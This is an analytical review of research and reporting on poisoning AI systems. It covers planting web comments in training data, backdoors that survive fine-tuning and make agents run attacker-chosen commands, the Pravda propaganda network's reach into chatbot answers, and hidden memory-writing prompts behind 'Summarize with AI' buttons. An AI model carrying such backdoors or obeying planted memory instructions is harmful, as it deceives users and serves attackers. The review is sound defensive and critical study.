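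Most training text comes from the rest of the web, and Graf and colleagues studied how an outsider might plant text there through public comment sections. They searched for comments in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They replaced real comments in the saved copies with planted text and ran the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3. For ethical reasons, they posted nothing on live sites.

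| Stage | Share that gets through | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the training set. This overstates the work, because most of the failures are pages with no comments, which an attacker can spot and skip. About 4% of the pages that have comments reach the training set, so 250 successes would take roughly 6,300 comments.

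The attack would also be harder in practice than in the simulation, which assumed that every comment section would accept the planted text. Real sites have spam filters, logins and moderators. A commercial developer may also filter its training data more strictly than Dolma 3's developers did. Graf and colleagues acknowledge both points.

Combining their figure with the 250-document result, as they do, is also a problem because their planted comments were much shorter than the documents in that earlier experiment. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would total about 9,400 words, while the 250 documents held 420,000 tokens. It is not known whether such short comments would have the same effect.

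The kind of poison also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish of the sort that Souly and colleagues had used, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning. Rewriting preserves sensible prose, so it is poorly suited to removing lies written that way. Advertising didn't work as a way to plant poison, because the text of automated adverts doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers save.

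### What later training removes

The effect of any text an outsider plants on the web has to survive fine-tuning on sample answers, training on people's preferences, and often a further stage that rewards the model for completing tasks correctly.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) gave the first substantial evidence that a backdoor planted during pre-training can survive later training. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, and the gibberish backdoor persisted through both fine-tuning and preference training. Souly and colleagues still call the evidence on persistence inconclusive. Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the larger ones, up to 7 billion parameters, had less than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their German-switching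 backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

The most serious result so far is from October 2026. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker when the trigger appeared. On a real machine, this would give the attacker much the same foothold as a conventional intrusion.

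After all the later training, the largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7% of the test prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. The trigger in these tests was a file path containing a particular company's name, which can occur naturally in a user's request. When the trigger was instead a rare string planted in material that the agent reads, the largest model issued the command 10.5% of the time. Models trained without poison never issued it. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on ordinary tests, so routine testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

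The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If every prompt had the same chance p of succeeding on a single attempt, then 1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927, so p is about 8%. Prompts differ, and uneven chances require a higher average to reach the same total, so the average must be at least 8%. For the rare string the minimum is about 0.35%. Hu and colleagues defend their measure on the grounds that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for an agent that thousands of people use, but a reader could easily take 92.7% to mean that the attack nearly always works.

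The attack also took far more than a few hundred documents. The team poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. They also tried much smaller doses, using the rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents, the rate was only 0.8%, so the results at this level are mostly noise from single training runs. The natural trigger might have worked better at low doses, but these experiments don't show that 250 documents could make an agent run malicious commands.

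Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, poison making up 0.1% of the tokens raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning cut this to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The study used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, so differences of a few points may be noise.

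The two teams planted different kinds of behaviour, which may explain the disagreement. Clean fine-tuning data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger, so fine-tuning has little chance to correct the model's response to it. A preference for Boeing can show up in any conversation about aircraft, so fine-tuning may weaken it by changing how the model answers questions in general. The teams also used different measures, as Graf and colleagues recorded which company the model favoured on average, while Hu and colleagues looked for one success in 32 attempts. If the kind of behaviour does explain the disagreement, backdoors survive fine-tuning better than general biases, although the propagandists and marketers who might want to poison a model are mostly interested in general biases.

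Even backdoors don't always survive later training. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, though the researchers planted them during fine-tuning, where an outsider has less access. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% but didn't remove it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues, however, found that preference training had almost no effect on their backdoor. So neither developers nor attackers can be sure whether a backdoor will survive later training.

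### False facts, ignored alerts and hard targets

Some attacks work without a trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation and found, in a study published in Nature Medicine, that the model became more likely to repeat harmful medical errors. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, more than twice the amount in Souly's 250 documents. Because the finding concerns a share of the data, it doesn't show that the same number of false articles would be enough in a much larger training set, which would also contain a larger amount of accurate medical text.

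Poisoning could also help with conventional intrusion if the target were a model that detects intruders. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, one from the Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, mislabelled as benign, to 1,000 correctly labelled alerts. After fine-tuning, both models classified every malicious alert from Alice as benign. Both also scored 82.7% on general alerts, up from 18.0% and 17.3% before fine-tuning, so a security team might have seen the poisoned version as an improvement.

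The experiment is weaker than it looks. The poisoned models may have stopped detecting malicious alerts altogether, rather than learning to ignore Alice's in particular. In the original dataset, 85% of the alerts were benign, so a model that called everything benign would score about 85%. The untuned Qwen model scored 17.3% and the poisoned model 82.7%. Those scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the first model called every alert malicious and the second called every alert benign. The share of other users' malicious alerts that the poisoned models missed would settle the question, but Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report it. They report that the cleanly tuned Qwen model already missed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so the poison had a smaller effect than the reported 100% suggests. They also acknowledge that the alerts were synthetic and all built the same way.

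Average success rates can also mislead by hiding large differences between individual attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make a model get one chosen input wrong, such as a particular photograph, without changing how it handles other inputs. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 900 such attacks on image classifiers, trying to get each of 100 aeroplane pictures misclassified as each of nine other things. They poisoned 1% of the training images and repeated every attack eight times. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but 59% of them worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

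The easy targets were pictures that a clean model already had trouble classifying. The success rate was 94% for those pictures, but as low as 47% for some classes where a clean model was consistently right. An average over randomly chosen targets is therefore a poor guide to the success of an attacker who needs one particular target and can't swap it for an easier one. Xu and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data and the model's design, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. Their main experiments cover image classifiers and leave out backdoors, so they don't undermine the 250-document result.

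### What has to go right for an outsider

An outsider who wants to poison a commercial language model through the web first needs enough of his text in the crawl. If he tries to plant text on 200,000 random pages, and each attempt has the 0.13% chance of success that Graf and colleagues estimated, he can expect 260 successes. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the number will be between about 230 and 290 95% of the time. But they would not be independent, because one spam blocklist, or one decision by the developer to drop all comments, could remove every planted text at once, and he would have no way of knowing that this had happened.

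The text then has to survive filtering. The defender has an advantage because, as Anthropic points out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. Graf and colleagues suggest, for example, comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as suspect.

Filtering works much better once the defender knows what to look for. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) built a filter for image datasets that compares each image with a small set that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. On a standard collection of small pictures, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the data. But somebody has to find the first poisoned examples, and people are bad at this. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48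 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the images that an attacker had subtly altered without changing the label.

Poisoning can change how often two features appear together without changing how common each one is. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, did this to the training data of image generators. Suppose half the faces in a dataset smile and half wear glasses, independently, so that 25% do both. An attacker could raise that share to 35%, raise the share that do neither to 35%, and cut the two mixed groups to 15% each. The correlation between the two features would rise from 0 to 0.4, but checking each feature separately would not reveal the change, because half the faces would still smile and half would still wear glasses. The attacker must be able to edit the dataset itself, which someone leaving comments on web pages can't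 do.

Next, the effect has to survive fine-tuning, preference training and whatever else the developer does. An outside attacker can't see this process or adjust the poison to it, and the developer may change it from one model to the next.

Finally, the model has to reach the public and behave badly in a way that benefits the attacker. Anthropic suggests that someone might put a gibberish trigger on particular websites so that AI systems fail when they read those pages. This might suit a publisher who wants to keep AI systems away, but it is hard to see how a criminal would profit. A backdoor that makes an agent run harmful commands would be worth much more. Hu and colleagues think the most practical defence is to check an agent's commands before they run, by restricting the agent's environment or having a person approve risky steps. This defence works regardless of what the trigger is or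 how the poison got in.

An attacker must get through all four stages, so with a 50% chance at each, he would succeed about 6% of the time. The 250-document study found that he doesn't need an enormous volume of text, but the other obstacles remain. An insider who can edit the training set directly faces far fewer obstacles, as does someone who only needs a chatbot to find a false page in a search, such as one published by the pro-Russian Pravda network.

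## The Pravda network: propaganda aimed at chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copies pro-Russian news, translates it automatically and republishes it in dozens of languages. It is not connected to the long-running site Pravda.ru. There is good evidence that the network publishes in enormous volume and that chatbots sometimes cite it, but nobody has yet shown that its articles changed a model's parameters during training. Writers who cite the network as proof that Russia is poisoning AI often fail to separate these three claims.

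### Who runs it and how much it publishes

Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It identified the operator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea owned by the web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, also traced the sites to Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025, but the sites kept publishing, as DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes. By then the network had more than 150 sites in over 80 languages. Its main sources were the Russian outlets TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT.

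On 3 February 2026, for example, twenty of the sites and nine Telegram channels published a story about a phone call in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". The posts cited a short item from Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. DFRLab found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet that reported the call and concluded that it probably never happened.

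The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, produced the most widely quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year. For *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), its researchers identified 97 distinct sites, spread over 182 domains and subdomains. They chose ten sites at random and counted what each one published in 48 hours. The average was 213.4 articles, which they scaled up to 20,273 for the whole network every two days. (Multiplying 213.4 by 97 actually gives about 20,700, but the slip hardly matters.)

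The small sample matters more. The ten sites published between 3 and 1,112 articles each, and the Serbian-language site supplied more than half the total. Without that site, the same method gives about 2 million articles a year. The researchers also knew of a site aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Adding it to the sample would raise the estimate to about 9 million. The network probably publishes millions of articles a year, but 3.6 million is a rough estimate from two weeks in January and February 2025. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, presents that estimate as a count of articles published in 2024.

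At least one of the main sites has since slowed down. NDR, a German public broadcaster, found that the German-language site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. That is an average of roughly 730 a day, but in June 2026 the site averaged about 100 a day.

Hardly anyone reads these articles. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites and 1,006 for a site about NATO, compared with 14.4 million for RT.com. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The network publishes so much for so few readers that it may be writing for machines, a practice the American Sunlight Project named "LLM grooming."

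### Links in Wikipedia

Wikipedia is one way the network's claims can reach models, because developers commonly train on it. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition had 580, together 79% of the total. The English edition had 133, the French 28 and the German 19.

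These links are weak evidence of a campaign aimed at chatbots. Most of them pointed to crimea-news.com, which DFRLab considers the first version of the network, and many others pointed to sites aimed at Ukraine. The investigators describe Wikipedia contributors adding the links but don't show that any of them worked for the network. An editor looking for a source on a local official or the date of a battle might have used the first page that came up. Some of the Ukrainian pages with these links are detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which a Russian propagandist would have little reason to promote.

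A model that trains on a Wikipedia page learns from the sentence containing a link rather than from the linked article. The link therefore matters mainly if that sentence repeats a false claim, or if a search engine treats the link as a recommendation and ranks the linked site higher. DFRLab and CheckFirst analysed the subjects of the pages but didn't report how many of the sentences were false. They also didn't report any edits timed to get false text into a Wikipedia snapshot, which researchers have shown to be possible.

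Some people cite the network to expose it. DFRLab and CheckFirst also found 153 Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts, with links to Pravda sites. Most of those notes debunked false claims or pointed out connections to Russian propaganda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, later found hundreds of other web pages that cite the network (*Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network*). The same article mentions an earlier ISD study in which popular chatbots rarely cited the network.

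### NewsGuard's audit

A chatbot that searches the web can find a Pravda page without help from Wikipedia and without having trained on the page. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it wrote an "innocent" prompt with a neutral question, a "leading" prompt that treated the claim as true, and a "malign" prompt meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Some of the malign prompts included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

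This gave 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of them, debunked it in 48.22%, and gave no real answer in 18.22%. In 56 answers, or about 12%, they linked to Pravda articles that spread the false claims. When asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a story based on a Russian fake video, four of the ten chatbots said yes and cited the network.

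These citations are good evidence that the network's pages sometimes affect what a chatbot tells its users. They don't show whether the pages were used in training, because a chatbot that links to a page has found it by searching. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) nonetheless reported that the articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". NewsGuard's own report encouraged this confusion by first describing an attack on the data that chatbots retrieve, then attributing the effect to saturation of their training data.

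The 33% figure doesn't measure the network's influence very well either. It represents about 151 false answers, at most 56 of which linked to one of the network's false stories. Some of the rest probably came from the two chatbots that never cite sources, and others may have drawn on RT or other sites with the same claims, since the network only republishes other people's material. NewsGuard had no comparison group to separate these possibilities.

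NewsGuard had run a similar audit in mid-2024, testing chatbots on false claims from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow and runs fake local news sites. The chatbots repeated those claims 32% of the time, almost the same as the 33% in the Pravda audit. The comparison is rough because the Pravda network also republishes some of Dougan's stories, but it suggests that the 33% mostly measured how badly chatbots handled Russian falsehoods in general.

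### The data-void explanation

In April 2025, academics ran a smaller test and reached a very different conclusion. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

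The researchers took five of their prompts from NewsGuard's report. Three covered false claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and the last five covered details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 links, and the prompts about obscure details produced the other 20. The prompts about debunked claims produced none in 96 answers.

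Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that a search turns up whatever else exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, the network should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. False answers and Pravda links were also largely separate problems in their results. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, while Copilot gave nearly all the links.

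The effective sample is smaller than 416 answers, because the answers came from 13 prompts asked 32 times each. Three of the four chatbots gave the same verdict on a false claim nearly every time, so the repeated runs added little information. Among the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting a false claim, about a third presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports". Such an answer could lead a reader to think that a fabricated story was open to debate.

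The data-void explanation also doesn't rule out grooming. A propagandist who wants chatbots to cite him has good reason to publish on subjects nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, ISD, 2025) describes LLM grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could do this, but reply that the network would then concentrate on obscure subjects instead of copying everything. That reply isn't convincing, because automated copying takes little effort, and a network that republishes everything in 80 languages will fill many data voids without targeting any of them.

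Their results do show that users who asked these chatbots about well-known subjects were unlikely to see the network cited. To be misled, a user would have to ask about something obscure, in wording close to a Pravda story, and the chatbot would have to repeat the story's claims without disputing them.

### Why the two tests disagree

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
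| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers with a link to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The tests found similar rates of chatbots linking to the network. But the highest rate of chatbots supporting a false claim was more than six times the lowest, and the choice of prompts probably explains much of this gap.

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Trump's social media app had never been available in Ukraine. Six accepted the premise and explained the supposed ban. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned the app, and none of the responses linked to the Pravda network, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

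NewsGuard's choice of prompts could explain much of the difference between its 33.55% rate of false answers and the 5% rate in the later test, but not all of it. Two-thirds of its prompts either assumed the false claim or tried to elicit it. If the innocent prompts had produced false answers only 5% of the time, the leading and malign ones would have had to produce them about 48% of the time to bring the total to 33.55%, which is believable for prompts meant to elicit misinformation. But four of ten chatbots also gave a wrong answer to NewsGuard's neutral question about the Azov battalion.

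The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They also criticise NewsGuard for publishing neither its full set of prompts nor a coding scheme. They are right about the prompts. NewsGuard did define its three scores, but not in enough detail for others to repeat the scoring.

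Timing may also have mattered. The academics ran their test on 22 April, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, and the report itself helped fill some of the data voids by explaining that the claims were false. In a quick retest that November, described in an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot both dismissed the Truth Social and Azov stories as false and linked to fact-checkers.

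Kurek, Bonilla and colleagues at the University of Michigan have designed an audit that could measure the effect of wording directly. Their paper, *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, describes 500 manual and 10,000 automated prompts based on the network's headlines. Each prompt uses either the original headline or a reworded one, in a question that is either sceptical or not. If chatbots cite the network mainly when a prompt repeats its exact words, ordinary users will rarely run into it. The abstract gives no results.

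Chatbots may also do best in English, because reliable English sources are plentiful. In some languages, state media make up a large share of web data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, estimates that share to be as high as 17.8%, in Uyghur. Centrum.cz reports that an Estonian journalist asked ChatGPT about local pro-Russian figures and repeatedly got answers that cited TASS. Alyukov and colleagues used only English prompts, so their 5% may be too low for languages with fewer reliable sources.

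### Tests in 2026

NDR's journalists repeated the exercise in 2026, and chatbots named the network as a source in 2 of 30 queries (7%). This is close to the previous year's 8%, but with so few queries the true rate could easily be 2% or 20%.

The British think tank Demos ran a much larger test that July, on false claims from a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the organization, which is under EU sanctions. Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), which relays a report in The Observer. About one answer in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power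 stations, citing the foundation.

The Demos result depends heavily on how answers are scored. About 17% of answers supported or amplified a claim, but the share rises to nearly half if it includes answers that used a claim without naming its source. By either measure, the problem persisted in newer models, at least for the claims Demos chose.

Chatbots also send some people directly to the network. Claude accounted for almost 10% of referrals to News Pravda in the last quarter of 2025, according to web-traffic analysis by Insight News, relayed in 24tv.ua's Ukrainian article *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. The article doesn't give the number of visits, so this share could be only a handful of people. None of these tests documents harm to a person who acted on the network's claims.

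### Has the network changed any model?

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is the most direct search for the network in training data. The web archive Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network in November 2024. A year later it held about 40,000 from the English-language site. The operators make archiving easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of the site's pages for crawlers, as many ordinary sites do. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so if a single release contained all 40,000 articles, they would make up 0.002% of it.

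DFRLab tested whether a model had learned from propaganda by giving it the opening of a known article and letting it continue. The model was Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. It reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. Llama also reproduced a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

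DFRLab couldn't run this test properly on the Pravda network because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. DFRLab also tested a site from Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023, but Llama didn't reproduce any of the text that the researchers tried. A page can be in the archive without a model memorising it, perhaps because the developer filtered it out.

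The researchers also looked at Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so Glassbridge had accidentally kept most of its propaganda out of the archive, which contained empty pages instead. Press releases on the same domains didn't use JavaScript, and Llama had memorised some of them, including companies' phone numbers.

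The evidence shows that state propaganda gets into the archives that developers use, and that at least one model memorised some of it. It doesn't fully support DFRLab's conclusions that training data "has already been compromised" and that the network's articles will almost certainly skew future models. A model that can recite an article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims in other answers, and DFRLab didn't test whether Llama's answers to ordinary questions about biological laboratories had changed.

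DFRLab and Centrum.cz both cite the 250-document experiment to suggest that the network has already published more than enough articles to poison a model. But that experiment planted a response to a rare trigger, whereas a general sympathy for Russia would have to appear without one. Graf and colleagues' experiment, which planted preferences about companies, is a closer match, but ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the effect in their largest model. Before any filtering, the share of English-language Pravda articles in a Common Crawl release would also be at most about a fiftieth of the poisoned share in that experiment. Still, a few dozen Pravda pages could make up most of a model's training data on a subject that almost nobody else covers.

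Developers can also leave the network out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. NewsGuard points out that this is only a partial fix, because the network's operators keep adding domains and the sites they copy from carry the same stories. Removing duplicate text, another common step, should work well against a network that publishes the same article dozens of times.

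Conventional state media may affect models more than the Pravda network does, because they publish far more original text and reputable sites quote them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* cites research by Waight and colleagues as evidence that governments' narratives influence models' responses. If so, a state can influence a model just by running large news outlets for human readers, without planning an attack on AI. That makes it even harder to attribute any pro-Russian bias in a model to TigerWeb.

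### What the operators want

Shevchenko and TigerWeb do not appear to have explained publicly what the network is for. The American Sunlight Project inferred that it was intended for machines, partly because the sites are unpleasant to use, with no search function, unreliable scrolling, and pictures that overlap the text. The researchers also note that the operators worked to improve the sites' search rankings, and that the network started in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

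None of this is conclusive. The sites may be badly made just because that was cheaper, and people were manipulating search results long before chatbots existed. The start date is also uncertain. NewsGuard puts the launch in April 2022, before ChatGPT, and DFRLab says the wider Portal Kombat network has spread pro-Kremlin content since 2014. The expansion into Western languages also followed the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik in March 2022, so TigerWeb may have been trying to get banned material to European readers again. The American Sunlight Project itself lists two other possible motives, saturating the internet and making claims seem true through repetition, and says all three could apply.

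Another motive is money. Alyukov and colleagues observe that the people running Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor who has to report results could point to millions of articles, whether or not people read them or chatbots use them.

Dougan has been the most open about wanting to influence AI. At a round table in Moscow on 27 January 2025, he said that "by pushing these Russian narratives" his side could "change worldwide AI". He also complained that existing models had learned from Western media and said that Russia needed to train models from its own perspective, so he may have been talking partly about building Russian models. The network republishes some of his stories, but NewsGuard doesn't show that he works for TigerWeb or speaks for it.

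Better evidence of intent comes from 73 documents that Bloomberg obtained from a different organisation, the Social Design Agency. This Russian company is under American, British and EU sanctions for its part in Kremlin disinformation campaigns. According to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, one plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. Staff would edit at least 100 items a month to influence search results and to "train" six AI platforms. Another proposal was for an Armenian imitation of Wikipedia, less than two months before the country's parliamentary election. Bloomberg found three similar sites, which their hosting provider later blocked.

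These documents show that people working for the Kremlin have planned to influence chatbots. They are partly sales proposals, so they don't show that the agency built everything it described or that any of it worked. They also don't show what TigerWeb intended, but they make it more plausible that another Russian contractor had the same idea.

### A new audience for old propaganda

The case doesn't show attackers giving up hacking. The investigators describe TigerWeb as a web company that republishes propaganda and don't accuse it of hacking. According to a biography summarised by Centrum.cz, Shevchenko started out in web development and search optimisation. The network's oldest sites were aimed at people in Russia and Ukraine. His business has grown by adding languages and domains, using much the same methods as companies that want chatbots to recommend their products.

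Statistics on AI and propaganda can also be misleading here. Centrum.cz reports, citing the EU's diplomatic service, that AI supported 27% of the cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025, a 259% increase on the year before. The figure covers cases in which propagandists used AI as a tool, for instance to write or translate, not attempts to corrupt a model. Alyukov and colleagues note that hostile groups also use AI for phishing and for finding software vulnerabilities, which makes conventional intrusion easier.

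Carl Miller, a co-author of the Demos study, thinks information operations are gradually moving from social media to AI services. He worries most about companion apps, where people talk to the same artificial character for months.

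## Planted recommendations in AI assistants

Businesses and criminals also try to influence what AI assistants tell people, usually for money. A software company might want an assistant to recommend its product, and a fraudster might want it to present his phone number as an airline's. Some target an assistant's saved notes (memory poisoning), and others target its web searches (retrieval poisoning).

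### Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" buttons

Many websites have a button that offers to summarise an article with the reader's AI assistant. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that some companies were hiding a second request behind these buttons, a practice they named "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, they reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

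Most of the published examples are instructions to summarise a page and then remember the website as a trusted source. A financial blog's prompt, for instance, told assistants to treat the blog as the "go-to source" on cryptocurrency in future conversations. One of the companies behind the prompts sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained a full sales pitch with a list of product features.

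Microsoft traced the companies' technique to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website. The tools' promoters call them a "growth hack" that adapts search engine optimisation (SEO), or getting websites to rank higher in search results, for language models.

### How a link can write to an assistant's memory

Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt. The link starts with the assistant's domain, such as chatgpt.com or claude.ai, followed by "?q=" and the prompt. When someone clicks the link, the assistant opens with the prompt already filled in and, in the cases Microsoft describes, runs it automatically.

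The assistant receives this text as if the user had typed it. An assistant with a memory feature may save a request to remember a website as a trusted source, because it looks much like a user's genuine preference, such as always getting formal answers.

The effect lasts because the assistant uses its saved notes in later conversations, whereas an ordinary prompt injection stops working when the conversation ends. Suppose the hotelier from the earlier example publishes a guide to his town, with a button that sends the assistant a request to summarize the guide and remember his hotel as the best place to stay. A reader clicks it in March and gets a good summary. In June she asks the same assistant where to stay, and it may recommend his hotel because of the note. She is unlikely to connect the recommendation with the button she clicked in March.

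The bias is in one reader's saved notes rather than in the model, so this is not training-data poisoning. She can delete the note in her assistant's settings. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists the technique as poisoning an AI agent's context. This approach reaches far fewer people than a poisoned model would, because the hotelier needs a click from each customer he hopes to influence.

### What the 50 prompts show

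Microsoft's study is good evidence that companies are trying to do this, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, because Microsoft did not count the memories that changed. Microsoft says that the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported. It also published a search query that lets some customers see which of their employees clicked such links, but it gave no figure for clicks.

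The researchers call the practice a "growing trend", but they give no count for an earlier period. Their count probably misses many cases, because it covers only links that appeared in emails and the buttons are mostly on websites. Still, Microsoft's claim that the technique is "already widespread" needs better support, because 31 companies is a small number and Microsoft sells products that detect this kind of link.

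The harms Microsoft describes are hypothetical. In one scenario, a small-business owner puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice and goes bankrupt. Microsoft doesn't report any such case.

Some of these distinctions are missing from later accounts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. The OECD's entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* gives the number of companies as "over 50", which appears to be the number of prompts. It also classifies the case as an incident in which harm has occurred, although Microsoft documented only attempts.

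### Are criminals poisoning memories too?

Microsoft says every case involved real companies, "not hackers or scammers". David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT-services company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that security researchers still produce most examples of memory poisoning and that attackers are not yet using it broadly.

Kasabji's view is compatible with Microsoft's study if "attackers" means criminals and spies. The 50 prompts show that memory poisoning has been used outside research, but the people using it were marketers.

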